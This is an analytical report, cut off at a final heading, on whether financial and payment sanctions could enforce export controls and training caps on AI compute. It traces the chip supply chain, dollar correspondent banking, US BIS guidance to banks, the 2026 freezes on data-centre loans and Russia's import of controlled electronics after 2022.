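# Using financial and payment sanctions to enforce limits on AI computing power

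## Compute limits, the chip trade and the payment system

Financial sanctions freeze a target's assets or forbid banks from handling its payments. Governments have long used them against weapons programmes, invasions and terrorist groups. A newer proposal would use them to enforce limits on computing power for artificial intelligence. Computing power, or compute, is the processing capacity developers use to train and run AI models. The United States already restricts which countries can buy the chips that supply it, and some researchers want an international ceiling on how much of it any project may use. Enforcing either limit requires a way to deal with a state that ignores it. One option is to cut that state off from international payments, so that it cannot pay for chips even when someone is willing to sell them.

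Whether financial and payment sanctions could enforce limits on AI computing power depends on how AI chips get from design offices to data centres and how dollars move between countries.

### Why governments try to limit compute

An AI developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is the easiest of these to govern. A large data centre draws so much electricity that it is hard to hide. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone who has downloaded a research paper can copy it at almost no cost. The US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Only a handful of firms can make the best chips.

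Analysts usually measure AI computing power in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from the research group Epoch AI, converts other chips by comparing how many 8-bit operations each can do per second. A Google TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so it counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, holds about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and the compute behind frontier language models has grown fivefold every year since 2020.

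Compute limits miss some risks, as Sastry and colleagues concede. Some specialised models could be dangerous even though they need little compute, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. Running one copy of a finished model also takes far less compute than training it. So compute limits mainly restrain the training of large new models and their large-scale use, and do much less to control a model that has already leaked.

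### From chip designer to data centre

The chain begins with a designer, which usually does not manufacture the chip. Nvidia, by far the biggest designer, reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier. AMD sells competing chips, Google and Amazon design their own, and Huawei is the main Chinese designer.

Designers send their plans to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to order. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all advanced AI chips. It took a record 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Samsung followed with 5.9% and the Chinese foundry SMIC with 5.4%, according to the same survey (蘇, *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, 2026). These shares cover chips of every kind, so they understate TSMC's share of the most advanced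 ones. TSMC depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch firm ASML supplies (TechInsights, *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*).

An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies share the market for this memory: SK Hynix had 50% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, has reached 10% of the wider memory market but does not appear in the high-bandwidth figures. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a step called advanced packaging. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, put TSMC's capacity for this step at roughly 80,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, with a target of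 about 130,000 a year later, and reported that Nvidia had secured more than 60% of it.

After packaging, more companies handle the chips. Server builders such as Dell, Supermicro and Foxconn mount them in machines with power supplies, cooling and networking. They sell these servers to data-centre owners directly or through many distributors and resellers in many countries. The chip designer can lose track of its chips at this stage. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) points out that Nvidia may book a sale when a server builder takes the chips, before the cloud company at the end of the chain receives them.

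Ownership of AI chips is concentrated, though less so than their manufacture. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, so other owners held roughly six million. Many AI developers own few chips and rent instead. OpenAI, for example, had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at that date, mostly in data centres owned by other companies.

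A government that wants to stop the production of AI chips has to deal with perhaps half a dozen companies, nearly all of them in the United States or allied countries. But a state under sanctions buys servers, new or second-hand, rather than ordering chips from TSMC, and it pays one of the many sellers further down the supply chain.

### Export controls and training caps

"Compute restriction" can mean two quite different kinds of rule. Only one of them exists, the export control, which is a law that forbids the sale of listed goods to certain destinations, users or uses, or requires a licence for it. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security introduced its first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022. They require a licence to send chips above a certain performance to China and other listed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU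 Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) describes their purpose as keeping Chinese companies from getting the compute they need for frontier models.

The United States has since both tightened and loosened the controls. Nvidia responded to the first version with weaker chips built for the Chinese market. It could sell these legally from late 2022 to October 2023 and again from about February 2024 to April 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that they made up around 15% of its sales in those periods. In December 2025 President Trump allowed sales to China of the H200, a full-strength chip one generation behind the best. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese companies could not order it until several months later, and that only certain institutions could do so. Few sales seem to have followed. Nvidia's forecast for the quarter after October 2026 assumes no revenue from data-centre compute in China,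 according to the summary of its filing in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

The United States has also tried to control chip sales to the rest of the world, because chips sold to a third country can be sent on to a forbidden one, which officials call diversion. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which sorted all countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips freely. China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other states under US arms embargoes could buy none. Every other country received a fixed allowance of 49,901 H100-equivalents through 2027, with more available to companies that met strict security conditions. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026. The replacement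 requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which the government considers diversion risks. It also covers data centres abroad that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

The other kind of restriction, an international cap on training, has so far only been proposed. It would limit the size of a training run, whoever carries it out and wherever the chips came from. Size is measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the run uses. For instance, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP everywhere.

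An export control limits a country's stock of chips, while a cap limits total computation, which also depends on how fast the chips are and how long they run. Even a modest stock can therefore exceed a cap if it runs for long enough. An H100 in a well-run cluster performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, so a thousand of them reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. At the price CSIS uses, roughly $1.25 billion for 50,000, a thousand H100s cost about $25 million, which almost any government can afford. Using sanctions to keep a country below a cap that low is therefore far harder than using them to keep it from matching the American frontier.

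### How a dollar payment crosses a border

Much of the international trade in electronics is paid for in dollars, and a dollar payment between two foreign companies normally involves an American bank. This is because each currency is a closed system and the funds do not travel, as the Bank of England's *Cross-border payments* explains. Banks hold accounts with one another and make payments through matching changes to the balances.

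Suppose a cloud company in Thailand owes a server builder in Taiwan $10 million. The Thai company instructs its bank to pay, and the bank takes the sum from the company's account. To get dollars to the builder's bank in Taiwan, the Thai bank needs a correspondent bank if neither bank holds an account with the other. A correspondent keeps accounts for both banks and makes the payment between them. For dollars, this is usually a large bank in New York, as BankPulse's *The Journey of a SWIFT Payment* describes. The New York bank subtracts $10 million from the Thai bank's balance and adds it to the Taiwanese bank's, so the dollars stay in New York. The Taiwanese bank then credits the server builder. If the two banks use different correspondents, those correspondents settle with each other through an American payment system.

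Banks send one another instructions through Swift, a messaging network with more than 11,500 members that is a cooperative owned by the institutions that use it. *The backbone of cross border transactions*, a banking blog post by fintechruminations, explains that Swift holds no customer money and settles nothing. Its messages carry the details of a transaction, and the banks settle it on their own books.

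For dollar payments, losing a correspondent bank in New York is a harsher penalty than exclusion from SWIFT, though news reports often treat exclusion as the ultimate financial penalty. Exclusion is serious, but the bank keeps its accounts and can in principle send payment instructions through a slower or less standard channel. A bank that loses its New York correspondent no longer has the dollar account those instructions would draw on. Different governments also control the two measures. SWIFT has its headquarters in Belgium and is subject to EU law, while the New York bank is subject to American law.

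Every bank along the chain checks the payment message against its own country's rules on sanctions and financial crime. These checks rely on names and are imperfect. According to the Bank of England, this is partly because some message formats accept only Latin letters, so a Chinese or Arabic name may arrive in several spellings, and because details that satisfied the first bank may lack information the third one needs. The checks also flag innocent companies whose names resemble sanctioned ones. The New York bank sees only a payer, a payee, an amount and perhaps an invoice reference, none of which shows that the payment is for servers.

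### The seller of the goods and the mover of the money

An export control binds the seller. Under the US rules, this includes the original exporter and anyone who later ships the chip to another country or transfers it to a new user in the same country. The rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology, so a reseller in Singapore that sends a Taiwanese-made Nvidia chip to Russia without a licence breaks US law even if the chip has never been in the United States. For controls based on how the buyer will use the chip, liability depends largely on what Morrison Foerster calls "knowledge". The seller is in breach if it knew of the forbidden use at the time of the transaction.

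A financial sanction binds whoever moves the money. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control runs the main sanctions list. Once it designates a person, company or bank by adding the name to that list, American banks must freeze the target's assets and refuse its payments, whatever they are for, unless an exemption applies. The banks need to recognise the name but don't need to know anything about chips. The United States can also threaten foreign banks that deal with the target with penalties, known as secondary sanctions. Foreign banks take this threat seriously because they need their own accounts in New York.

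Controls on chip exports and controls on payments therefore each catch cases that the other misses. A buyer who pays in cash, or in a currency that doesn't pass through New York, avoids the payment controls but still needs a seller who will break the export rules, and a buyer who has found such a seller still has to get the money to them. One American rule, General Prohibition 10, links the two directly by forbidding anyone, including banks, to finance or service goods knowing that their export broke the controls. A false identity defeats both controls at once. A front company with a clean name and a plausible address, in a country under no restrictions, looks like an ordinary customer to the reseller and an ordinary payer to the bank. Neither control applies to chips that a state makes at home and pays for in its own currency.

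### Determined states and the three aims of a sanction

Most companies and many governments would give up a project if continuing it meant losing access to the dollar. The hard case is a determined state, one that treats a programme as vital and accepts high economic costs to continue it. Whether sanctions work against such a state depends on which of three aims they are meant to achieve.

The most demanding goal is denial, which means the state does not get the goods. For compute, denial succeeds if fewer chips arrive than the state needs to exceed the limit. A sanction that stops 95% of purchases might succeed if the state needs a million chips but fail if it needs only a thousand.

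A sanction can also delay a programme and make it more expensive. Middlemen charge for their risk, shipments go missing, and engineers spend months on mismatched second-hand equipment. The delay probably matters more than the money. If smuggling doubled the price of a thousand H100s, the bill would rise from $25 million to $50 million, and no government that had staked its security on the project would stop for that. How much the delay matters depends on the kind of limit. While the compute used by the leaders grows fivefold a year, a state held back by two years trains with one twenty-fifth as much, and an export control meant to preserve a lead has succeeded. Under a fixed international cap, delay only postpones the date on which the state exceeds the cap, which still helps if the other parties use the time for inspection or negotiation.

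The last aim is to persuade the government to stop by choice. For this aim, damage to the wider economy matters more than the chips that still get through, and the government must also believe that the damage will end if it complies. A determined state is by definition the least likely to respond to that pressure. Against such a state, a payment cut-off has to work mainly through denial and delay, unless the damage can exceed what even that state will tolerate.

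## How a payment cut-off would stop a chip purchase

Suppose a government under a US arms embargo wants 10,000 H100-class chips. At roughly $31,000 each, a typical price in 2025, they would cost about $310 million and arrive in 1,250 servers of eight chips each. The chips would have less than 1% of the compute in Colossus 2, but a training run using them would exceed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days.

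No seller that follows the rules will deal with this government directly, so a state-backed institute sets up a front company in a third country to order from a server reseller in Malaysia. The two companies agree on ordinary terms, with 30% ($93 million) due in advance and the remaining $217 million on delivery.

### From the order to the final payment

The reseller knows more about this purchase than any other outsider. It knows the product, the quantity, the customer's name and whatever the customer has told it about the data centre where the servers will go. If it doesn't have 1,250 servers in stock, it must order them from a server builder, which learns the reseller's name and perhaps a stated end user. The chip designer probably learns even less. Any of these companies can refuse the order. No bank is involved yet, unless the front company needs to borrow.

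Next, the front company tells its bank to send the deposit. This bank opened the account, so it has the company's registration papers, the names of its declared owners and a record of earlier payments. It has the best chance of any bank in the chain of noticing that a three-month-old company with no trading history has suddenly received $93 million. It can ask for the invoice, hold the payment or close the account. Whether it does so depends on its country's laws and on how much it fears American penalties.

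The dollars then move through a correspondent bank in New York, which has never dealt with either company. In practice, software compares the names in the payment message with the sanctions lists, and no person reviews the payment. If a name matches, the bank freezes the money, and the buyer loses $93 million and gets no chips. Otherwise the payment continues to the reseller's bank in Malaysia. That bank knows its customer sells servers, so a large payment for servers looks like a good sale.

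Different people handle the shipment. The freight forwarder and customs officers see crates, a declared description and a delivery address, but not who paid. Since 19 November 2026, chips going to Malaysia have needed a US licence unless the recipient belongs to an American company, so American licensing officers may also see the deal before the chips move. The front company could look for a reseller outside the five countries the new rule covers, though the Commerce Secretary can add more.

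The final $217 million follows the same route as the deposit, but by then the state has its chips. If the United States sanctions the front company at this point, the New York bank freezes the payment, the state keeps 10,000 chips for which it has paid $93 million, and the reseller takes the loss. A freeze only denies the state the chips if it comes before the servers leave the warehouse. A later freeze still has some deterrent value, because other resellers will demand the full price in advance and buyers will have more money at risk.

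### The financial tools

Designation is the simplest tool for a bank to apply, since the bank only has to match a name. But the US Treasury must first learn the front company's name, and its owners can register a new company in days.

Sanctioning the institute behind the front company helps only if the ownership is visible. US and EU sanctions rules use a 50% ownership threshold to decide whether a company belongs to a sanctioned party (Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues, *Using the financial system to enforce export controls*, Bruegel, 2024). An institute could stay below that threshold by holding 40% and putting the rest in the names of friendly businesspeople. EU money-laundering law has a broader test, which covers whoever ultimately owns or controls the company and treats a stake of more than 25% as a sign of ownership.

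Disconnecting a bank from SWIFT affects all its customers, including importers of food and medicine. When the European Union orders a disconnection, many other banks will decide that taking the bank's instructions by slower means isn't worth the trouble. Disconnection does little to stop this purchase, however, unless the disconnected bank is in the payment chain. The government's own banks may have lost SWIFT access years ago, while the front company uses a still-connected bank in a third country. The government then only has to get money into the front company's account there, perhaps from export earnings it already holds abroad.

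Losing its correspondent accounts would hurt the front company's bank more. The US Treasury can forbid American banks to hold accounts for a foreign bank, and American banks sometimes close such accounts themselves because the risk outweighs the fees. A bank without a New York account can still ask another foreign bank to make its dollar payments, but that bank then risks losing its own account.

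Secondary sanctions turn this possibility into a threat against banks in countries that have imposed no sanctions themselves. One model is a US executive order of December 2023, which Hilgenstock and colleagues describe as letting the Treasury act against foreign banks that handle significant transactions for Russia's military industry. The Treasury can restrict or close their correspondent accounts or freeze their property in the United States. A similar order for compute could cover any bank that handles chip purchases for a named state. The front company's bank might charge a fee of 0.5%, or about $1.6 million on the whole purchase, and few banks would risk a large dollar business for that amount.

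Export-control officials can make a comparable threat to companies that aren't banks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an Entity List of parties that need a licence to receive goods under US export controls. BIS can add a foreign company that has broken no US law, which the law firm Crowell & Moring describes as functionally a type of "secondary sanction". A reseller that depends on Nvidia products has as much reason to fear being listed as a bank has to fear losing access to dollars.

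The four financial tools all require a name that the authorities already know. The fifth tool, liability under General Prohibition 10, can apply even when no party to the transaction is on a list. It prohibits anyone who knows that an export violation has happened or is about to happen from financing, buying, storing, using or lending the controlled item. It therefore covers the deposit in this purchase, even though the chips have not yet moved. But because it depends on an export violation, a bank would not break it by financing a training run in which a state used legally bought chips to exceed an international training cap. Governments that wanted to enforce a cap this way would first have to write it into their export controls or pass a separate ban on financing.

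### What BIS expects of a bank

General Prohibition 10 is an old rule, but banks had little reason to worry about it until BIS published *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions* (2024). The law firm Paul Weiss believes this was BIS's first formal indication that it might bring cases against American or foreign banks for directly breaking export controls.

Under the guidance, a bank knows about a violation if it is sure of it or aware that it is highly probable. Investigators can infer that awareness if staff ignored the facts they had or deliberately avoided finding out. The Malaysian reseller's bank therefore can't escape liability by leaving an alarming email unopened.

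BIS recommends that banks check new customers when they open an account, and again at regular intervals. Banks should compare names with the Entity List and several other export-control lists, and with trade records of companies that have shipped sensitive goods to Russia since 2023. They should do the same for their customers' customers where appropriate. A bank doesn't have to drop a customer that matches, but it should find out whether the customer trades in controlled goods and, if so, ask it to certify that it has proper controls.

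BIS accepts that banks usually lack the information to judge a transaction in advance, and it generally doesn't want them to try. The exception is cross-border payments that probably relate to exports. BIS asks banks to screen these in real time against a few high-risk lists, which cover people who have lost their export privileges, the military-intelligence bodies of ten countries (among them China, Russia, Iran and North Korea) and part of the Entity List. Banks should check the sender and recipient in the payment message and any other party they already know of, but they don't have to ask for more names. If they find a match, they should hold the payment until they can establish that the export is legal.

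Our front company is on none of these lists, so its $93 million would pass. The bank might still catch it in the later review that BIS also recommends. Four warning signs should make a bank stop dealing with a customer unless it can resolve them:

- The customer refuses to give details of the end user, the intended use or its own ownership.
- A party's name matches or resembles one on a restricted list.
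- A party shares an address with a listed company, or uses an address that BIS has linked to diversion.
- A payment due from a country of concern is switched at the last minute to another country or company.

If the bank finds a warning sign after the deposit, it has "knowledge" when it handles the final payment. BIS can also supply that knowledge. If the New York bank files a suspicious activity report with the Treasury, BIS may reply with other information, for example that the front company works for the state institute. The bank then can't claim ignorance and must refuse the remaining $217 million. This may be the most useful part of the arrangement, because it combines a bank's record of a payment with intelligence that the bank could never have obtained. If this exchange of information happens quickly enough, BIS can also try to stop the shipment.

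The guidance covers foreign banks as well as American ones. BIS claims authority over controlled goods "even when no U.S. person or U.S. financial institution is involved", and General Prohibition 10 applies to financial institutions in any country. Paul Weiss notes that the duty to file suspicious activity reports doesn't bind foreign banks in the same way. The front company's own bank is therefore liable if it knows of a violation, but it doesn't have to report its suspicions to the U.S. government.

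### Chips and data-centre loans since 2025

BIS applied these ideas to AI chips in May 2025 with its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which gives sellers eleven warning signs. Several would fit the front company, such as having bought no advanced chips before the October 2022 controls, having almost no presence online or refusing to say where it will install the servers. BIS also suggests that sellers ask the data centre to confirm in writing that it has the power, cooling and space to run the equipment, and says sites above 10 megawatts deserve extra scrutiny. Ten thousand H100s and the rest of their servers need about 13 megawatts, so the buyer would have to show a site above that threshold or split the order among smaller ones.

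The same document warns that US persons may need a licence to support AI training for companies based in China or other embargoed countries, but only if they know that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS's earlier guidance to banks gave financing as an example of support. A loan for a large civilian model falls outside the warning.

A second notice, BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), names three of Huawei's Ascend chips and presumes that their design or manufacture broke US export controls. A bank that finances a data centre full of them could therefore be breaking US law even if no American company sold anything. According to Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025), BIS first announced that using these chips anywhere in the world was a violation,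 then removed that wording but kept the presumption. China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who helped carry out the measure could face legal consequences, so a bank with branches in both New York and Shanghai can't satisfy both governments.

Trade lawyers took the notices as a warning to banks. In Export Compliance Daily's *Former BIS Official*, Tamer Soliman of the law firm Mayer Brown said that large financial firms have long managed sanctions and money-laundering risk but have a "real need to get up to speed on export controls". Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes two patterns for banks to look for. One is payers that don't match the end users named in the shipping documents, as in several prosecuted smuggling cases. The other is new companies that start making large cross-border payments soon after a rule changes.

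In 2026 BIS made it harder for banks to claim they hadn't understood the rules. On 31 May it confirmed that a company needs a licence to buy advanced chips if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the company itself is located (Tech Times, *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole*, 2026). Lawyers regarded this as more a clarification than a new restriction (Liu, *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, 2026). The larger change came in November with BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which introduced the licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. The Treasury also runs the sanctions lists, so its part in an export rule suggests that export controls and sanctions are moving closer together.

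Morrison Foerster puts the rule's threshold for data centres that rent compute to Chinese companies at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. About 760 H100s reach that threshold. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) concludes that the threshold covers almost any AI data centre.

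Lenders reacted within days to the new US chip curbs. The Business Times' *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026) reports that Zankore, an Indonesian cloud company, had signed a loan of up to $3.1 billion in September to pay for Nvidia chips and other infrastructure. Citigroup, ING and other lenders began to ask whether the chips could legally enter Indonesia and what would happen if Washington delayed or withdrew a licence. Efforts to spread the loan among more banks stalled, and Zankore has not drawn any of the money. Citing Bloomberg, Faisal's *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (2026) counts four loans worth $7.8 billion, for data centres serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, that face delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. No borrower had reported a cancellation. A private credit fund stepped back from a $300 million loan to buy Nvidia chips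 for a data centre in Thailand, according to The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026).

These loans are good evidence that an export rule can work through banks even when nobody has sanctioned the borrower. They are weaker evidence that it would stop a determined state. A lender has months to examine a project and reads its contracts. It also loses money if the chips never arrive, so it has its own reason to ask about licences. A government that pays $310 million from its own funds needs no loan, so no lender would ask it about licences.

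### What the bank can't see

How much a bank learns about a purchase depends on how the parties arrange payment. In open-account trade, the seller sends an invoice and the buyer pays it by ordinary bank transfer. Most international trade works this way, as does the front company's purchase in our example. The banks see the companies' names and the amount, but not the invoice.

With a letter of credit, the buyer's bank promises to pay the seller once the seller presents certain documents, typically an invoice, a transport document and perhaps a certificate of inspection. The bank reads these before it pays, so it can compare the buyer with the consignee and may notice that a company which claims to sell furniture is importing 1,250 servers. But the bank may still have little information about the goods. Hilgenstock and colleagues note that a description of the goods is optional in letters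 of credit. The bank also checks only the documents, not the shipment, so it may not notice if the seller describes AI servers as network adapters in all of them.

A buyer with something to hide will naturally choose open account. The seller must then either trust the buyer or receive enough money in advance, which a state can afford to pay. The knowledge standard may also push trade towards open account, since a bank that handles documents takes on more legal risk than one that only forwards money. Open account also limits the use of the warning signs in the official guidance, because a bank that has never seen the shipping documents can't notice that the payer is missing from them.

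### Using money-laundering controls to find chips

Hilgenstock and colleagues propose to close this gap with the checks that banks already use against money laundering. Banks must verify who their customers are, look for their real owners, watch for unusual payments and report suspicious ones. Smugglers of controlled goods hide behind the same sort of front companies as money launderers. The goods may never pass through a country that has imposed the controls, but a Western bank will usually handle a payment somewhere in the chain if the original seller is a Western company or the buyer pays in dollars.

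The paper's main recommendation is that governments make banks and companies disclose more about cross-border payments, including those sent through SWIFT, and add customs codes to control lists so that a computer can match payments against the lists. It also recommends replacing the 50% ownership test with the stricter test from money-laundering law, requiring manufacturers to investigate their customers as banks do, and fining those that don't. Banks built large compliance departments only after regulators had imposed heavy penalties, and the paper predicts that other companies will respond to the same incentive.

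Governments already use parts of this system. In May 2026, the US Treasury alerted banks to procurement networks that supply Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Treasury listed warning signs, such as the misuse of front companies, and asked banks to file suspicious activity reports (Willkie, 2026).

One objection to screening payments is the number of false alarms. Suppose a bank handles ten million cross-border payments a year, and 100 of them are for smuggled chips. A check that catches 90% of those payments and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce 90 correct alarms and about 100,000 false ones. If each false alarm takes half an hour to clear, the bank would need 50,000 hours of work a year, or nearly 30 full-time analysts. A global bank could afford that, but delaying 100,000 legitimate payments would be harder to justify. The analysts may also be unable to tell which payments are for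 smuggled chips unless someone sends them the invoices.

AI chip purchases are easier to spot than the electronics purchases that Hilgenstock and colleagues considered. Russia imported high-priority goods in more than a million transactions in 2023, with an average value of about $12,000. A $310 million purchase is much more conspicuous. If the bank checked only payments above $1 million to companies that sell servers, it might have 50,000 to examine, and the same 1% error rate would give 500 false alarms. The front company could split its purchase into payments below $1 million, but it would need more than 300 of them, and software can detect that pattern. Customs codes would help less, because the code for an AI server also covers ordinary servers.

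Cost is a bigger problem for small banks, which have fewer compliance staff but, according to Hilgenstock and colleagues, play a major role in trade finance. They concede that enforcement will burden both companies and authorities, and warn that banks already produce paperwork that satisfies their supervisors without identifying any illegal trade. A new reporting duty could easily add to that paperwork. Payments could also move to the banks that check least.

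Banks may also over-comply. A bank that faces a large penalty for one bad customer, and earns little from each good one, may drop the whole group, for example by refusing every new server reseller in Malaysia, including the honest ones. Zankore's stalled loan gives some idea of the harm. Zankore is a joint project of Nokia, Nvidia and the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat, so it is unlikely to be a front, yet its loan has stalled along with those of companies that serve Chinese customers. The lenders' caution is reasonable, since the project needs a licence that it may not get. But if caution like this spreads, governments in South-East Asia will have less reason to cooperate with the next restriction.

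### When payment sanctions add something

If Nvidia, the server builders and every reseller refuse to supply the state, the purchase fails at the order stage and payment sanctions add nothing. Payment sanctions are useful when the state tries to buy from someone who already owns chips, because Nvidia can refuse to sell new chips but has little control over what existing owners do with theirs. The state could buy enough this way, since it needs only one six-hundredth of the compute that the largest cloud companies did not hold at the end of 2025.

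Payment sanctions give governments leverage over the businesses that help a buyer get and run chips. A reseller needs a bank to receive its money, and probably also needs credit to buy stock. A financier has a dollar business to protect. A data centre's landlord may never have bought a chip, so export controls on sales barely threaten it, but it can lose its bank account if it houses servers for a sanctioned customer. The landlord is also exposed for longer, because a purchase involves two payments, while 13 megawatts of servers need space, electricity and repairs every month, and each payment gives a bank another chance to notice a problem. A state that ships the chips home and runs them on its own grid avoids this risk.

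Payment sanctions matter most when a reseller is dishonest. Such a reseller will sign whatever certificate the law requires, so export controls don't stop the sale. A bank may still stop the deal if it recognises the front company or if an intelligence agency identifies the company in time.

If the front company pays the reseller in yuan or dirhams, no American bank can freeze the money. The reseller still needs a licence, and either company's bank still breaks General Prohibition 10 if it knows the reseller has none. American officials can respond by putting the reseller on the Entity List or by threatening the banks' other dollar business. They have much less leverage over a bank that does no dollar business, which is why Chinese payment systems matter.

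## Russia since 2022: controlled electronics under bank sanctions

Russia is the closest recent test of export controls and bank sanctions used together. In 2022 a coalition led by the United States and the European Union stopped selling Russia the components its weapons industry needs and cut much of its banking system off from dollars and euros. The Russian government was determined to get the components because it was fighting a war and considered them vital. It also had oil money and neighbours willing to trade.

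### What governments imposed in 2022

The United States announced export controls on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, covering both American goods and goods made abroad with American technology. The EU and the United Kingdom followed within days. Western countries eventually banned exports that had made up 36% of Russia's pre-war imports by value, according to *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025).

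Customs services cannot police a third of a large country's imports equally well, so the United States, the EU, Britain and Japan agreed on a shorter list of "common high priority items", often called battlefield goods. The list drew on the parts that Ukrainians found in captured or exploded Russian weapons. It has 50 customs codes, with integrated circuits at the top, followed by radio and navigation equipment, other electronics, bearings and optics, and the machine tools that Russia would need to make such parts itself.

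The coalition froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, roughly half the total. The EU cut seven Russian banks off from SWIFT in March 2022, including VTB, the country's second largest, and added Sberbank, the largest, in June. Gazprombank stayed connected because European countries paid for gas through it. The US Treasury froze VTB's American assets and closed Sberbank's correspondent accounts in New York.

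None of these financial measures targeted electronics purchases. An importer could move its account to a smaller, unsanctioned bank or pay with money it already held abroad. For almost two years, banks did little to help enforce the export controls.

### What the import records show

The best-known estimate of the controlled goods that still reached Russia comes from the Kyiv School of Economics (KSE). Hilgenstock and colleagues use its data in the Bruegel paper that proposed giving banks a role in enforcement. The researchers picked out the shipments into Russia that fell under the 50 codes. For each one, they tried to identify the company behind the product, the country where it was made, the final seller and the place it was shipped from. They could trace the whole chain for 80% of the 2023 trade by value.

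Before the controls, Russia imported an average of $1.08 billion of battlefield goods a month. The average fell to $0.59 billion after the invasion, then recovered to $1.06 billion. The low period lasted only five months, from March to July 2022. For 2023 as a whole the imports came to $12.5 billion, which the paper puts at 2% below the pre-invasion level. (Its monthly figures for 2021 add up to $13.2 billion, so a comparison of calendar years gives a gap of about 5%.)

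The goods reached Russia by different routes:

| Place of final shipment to Russia | Share of value, 2021 | Share of value, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries in the export-control coalition | 50.9% | 5.7% |
| Mainland China | 27.2% | 56.3% |
| Hong Kong | 14.4% | 19.3% |
| Turkey | 0.2% | 5.7% |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.4% | 4.2% |

Direct trade with the coalition had almost ended, yet companies headquartered in coalition countries still made 40.3% of the goods. Most of their products came from factories in third countries and passed through a middleman. Intel alone accounted for $474 million in 2023. Dell, with $130 million, and Supermicro, with $95 million, were among the twenty largest producers, and both also build AI servers. Of the foreign parts that investigators had identified in Russian weapons, 95% came from coalition producers. Hilgenstock and colleagues point out that this could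 mean either that Russia was unable to replace Western parts or that it never had to try.

A later study from the same institute, with one of the same authors, reaches a much more favourable result. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, find that imports of battlefield goods fell by more than half in value and stayed down for an extended period. They use different records from the earlier study, adding up what other countries report having sold to Russia, because Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in 2022. The figures exclude the United Arab Emirates and are incomplete for Hong Kong, but Risinger and Hilgenstock estimate that they still cover 97–98% of Russia's imports.

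The shipment records probably deserve more weight for 2023, because sellers in third countries have good reason to hide sales to Russia from their own governments, while Russian importers have much less reason to hide the same goods from Russian customs. KSE Institute headlined the October 2026 edition of the tracker "Official Trade Data May Understate Russia's Imports of War-Critical Goods".

Even the shipment records don't fully capture goods entering Russia from Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which share a customs union with it. In *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024) describe an even simpler way to evade sanctions. An exporter declares goods for a country on the far side of Russia and sends them across Russian territory, but the destination never records their arrival. They also find signs that exporters declared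 banned goods under the codes of similar permitted ones.

It isn't clear how much such detours matter. In an earlier study, Chupilkin and colleagues found that extra EU exports of sanctioned goods to the Caucasus and Central Asia equaled only a small fraction of the lost direct trade, though the fraction was large for some products. Risinger and Hilgenstock also see little evidence of large-scale diversion through the customs union, with network equipment the main exception.

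Russian import data has been less complete since the end of 2024. The Russian outlet The Insider, in an article reposted by benborges.xyz (2025), found that about 180 categories of goods had disappeared from the data at once, including computers, routers and integrated circuits. The EU or the United States restricts all of them. Nobody outside Russia can now repeat the 2023 estimate with the same confidence.

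### Why value overstates volume

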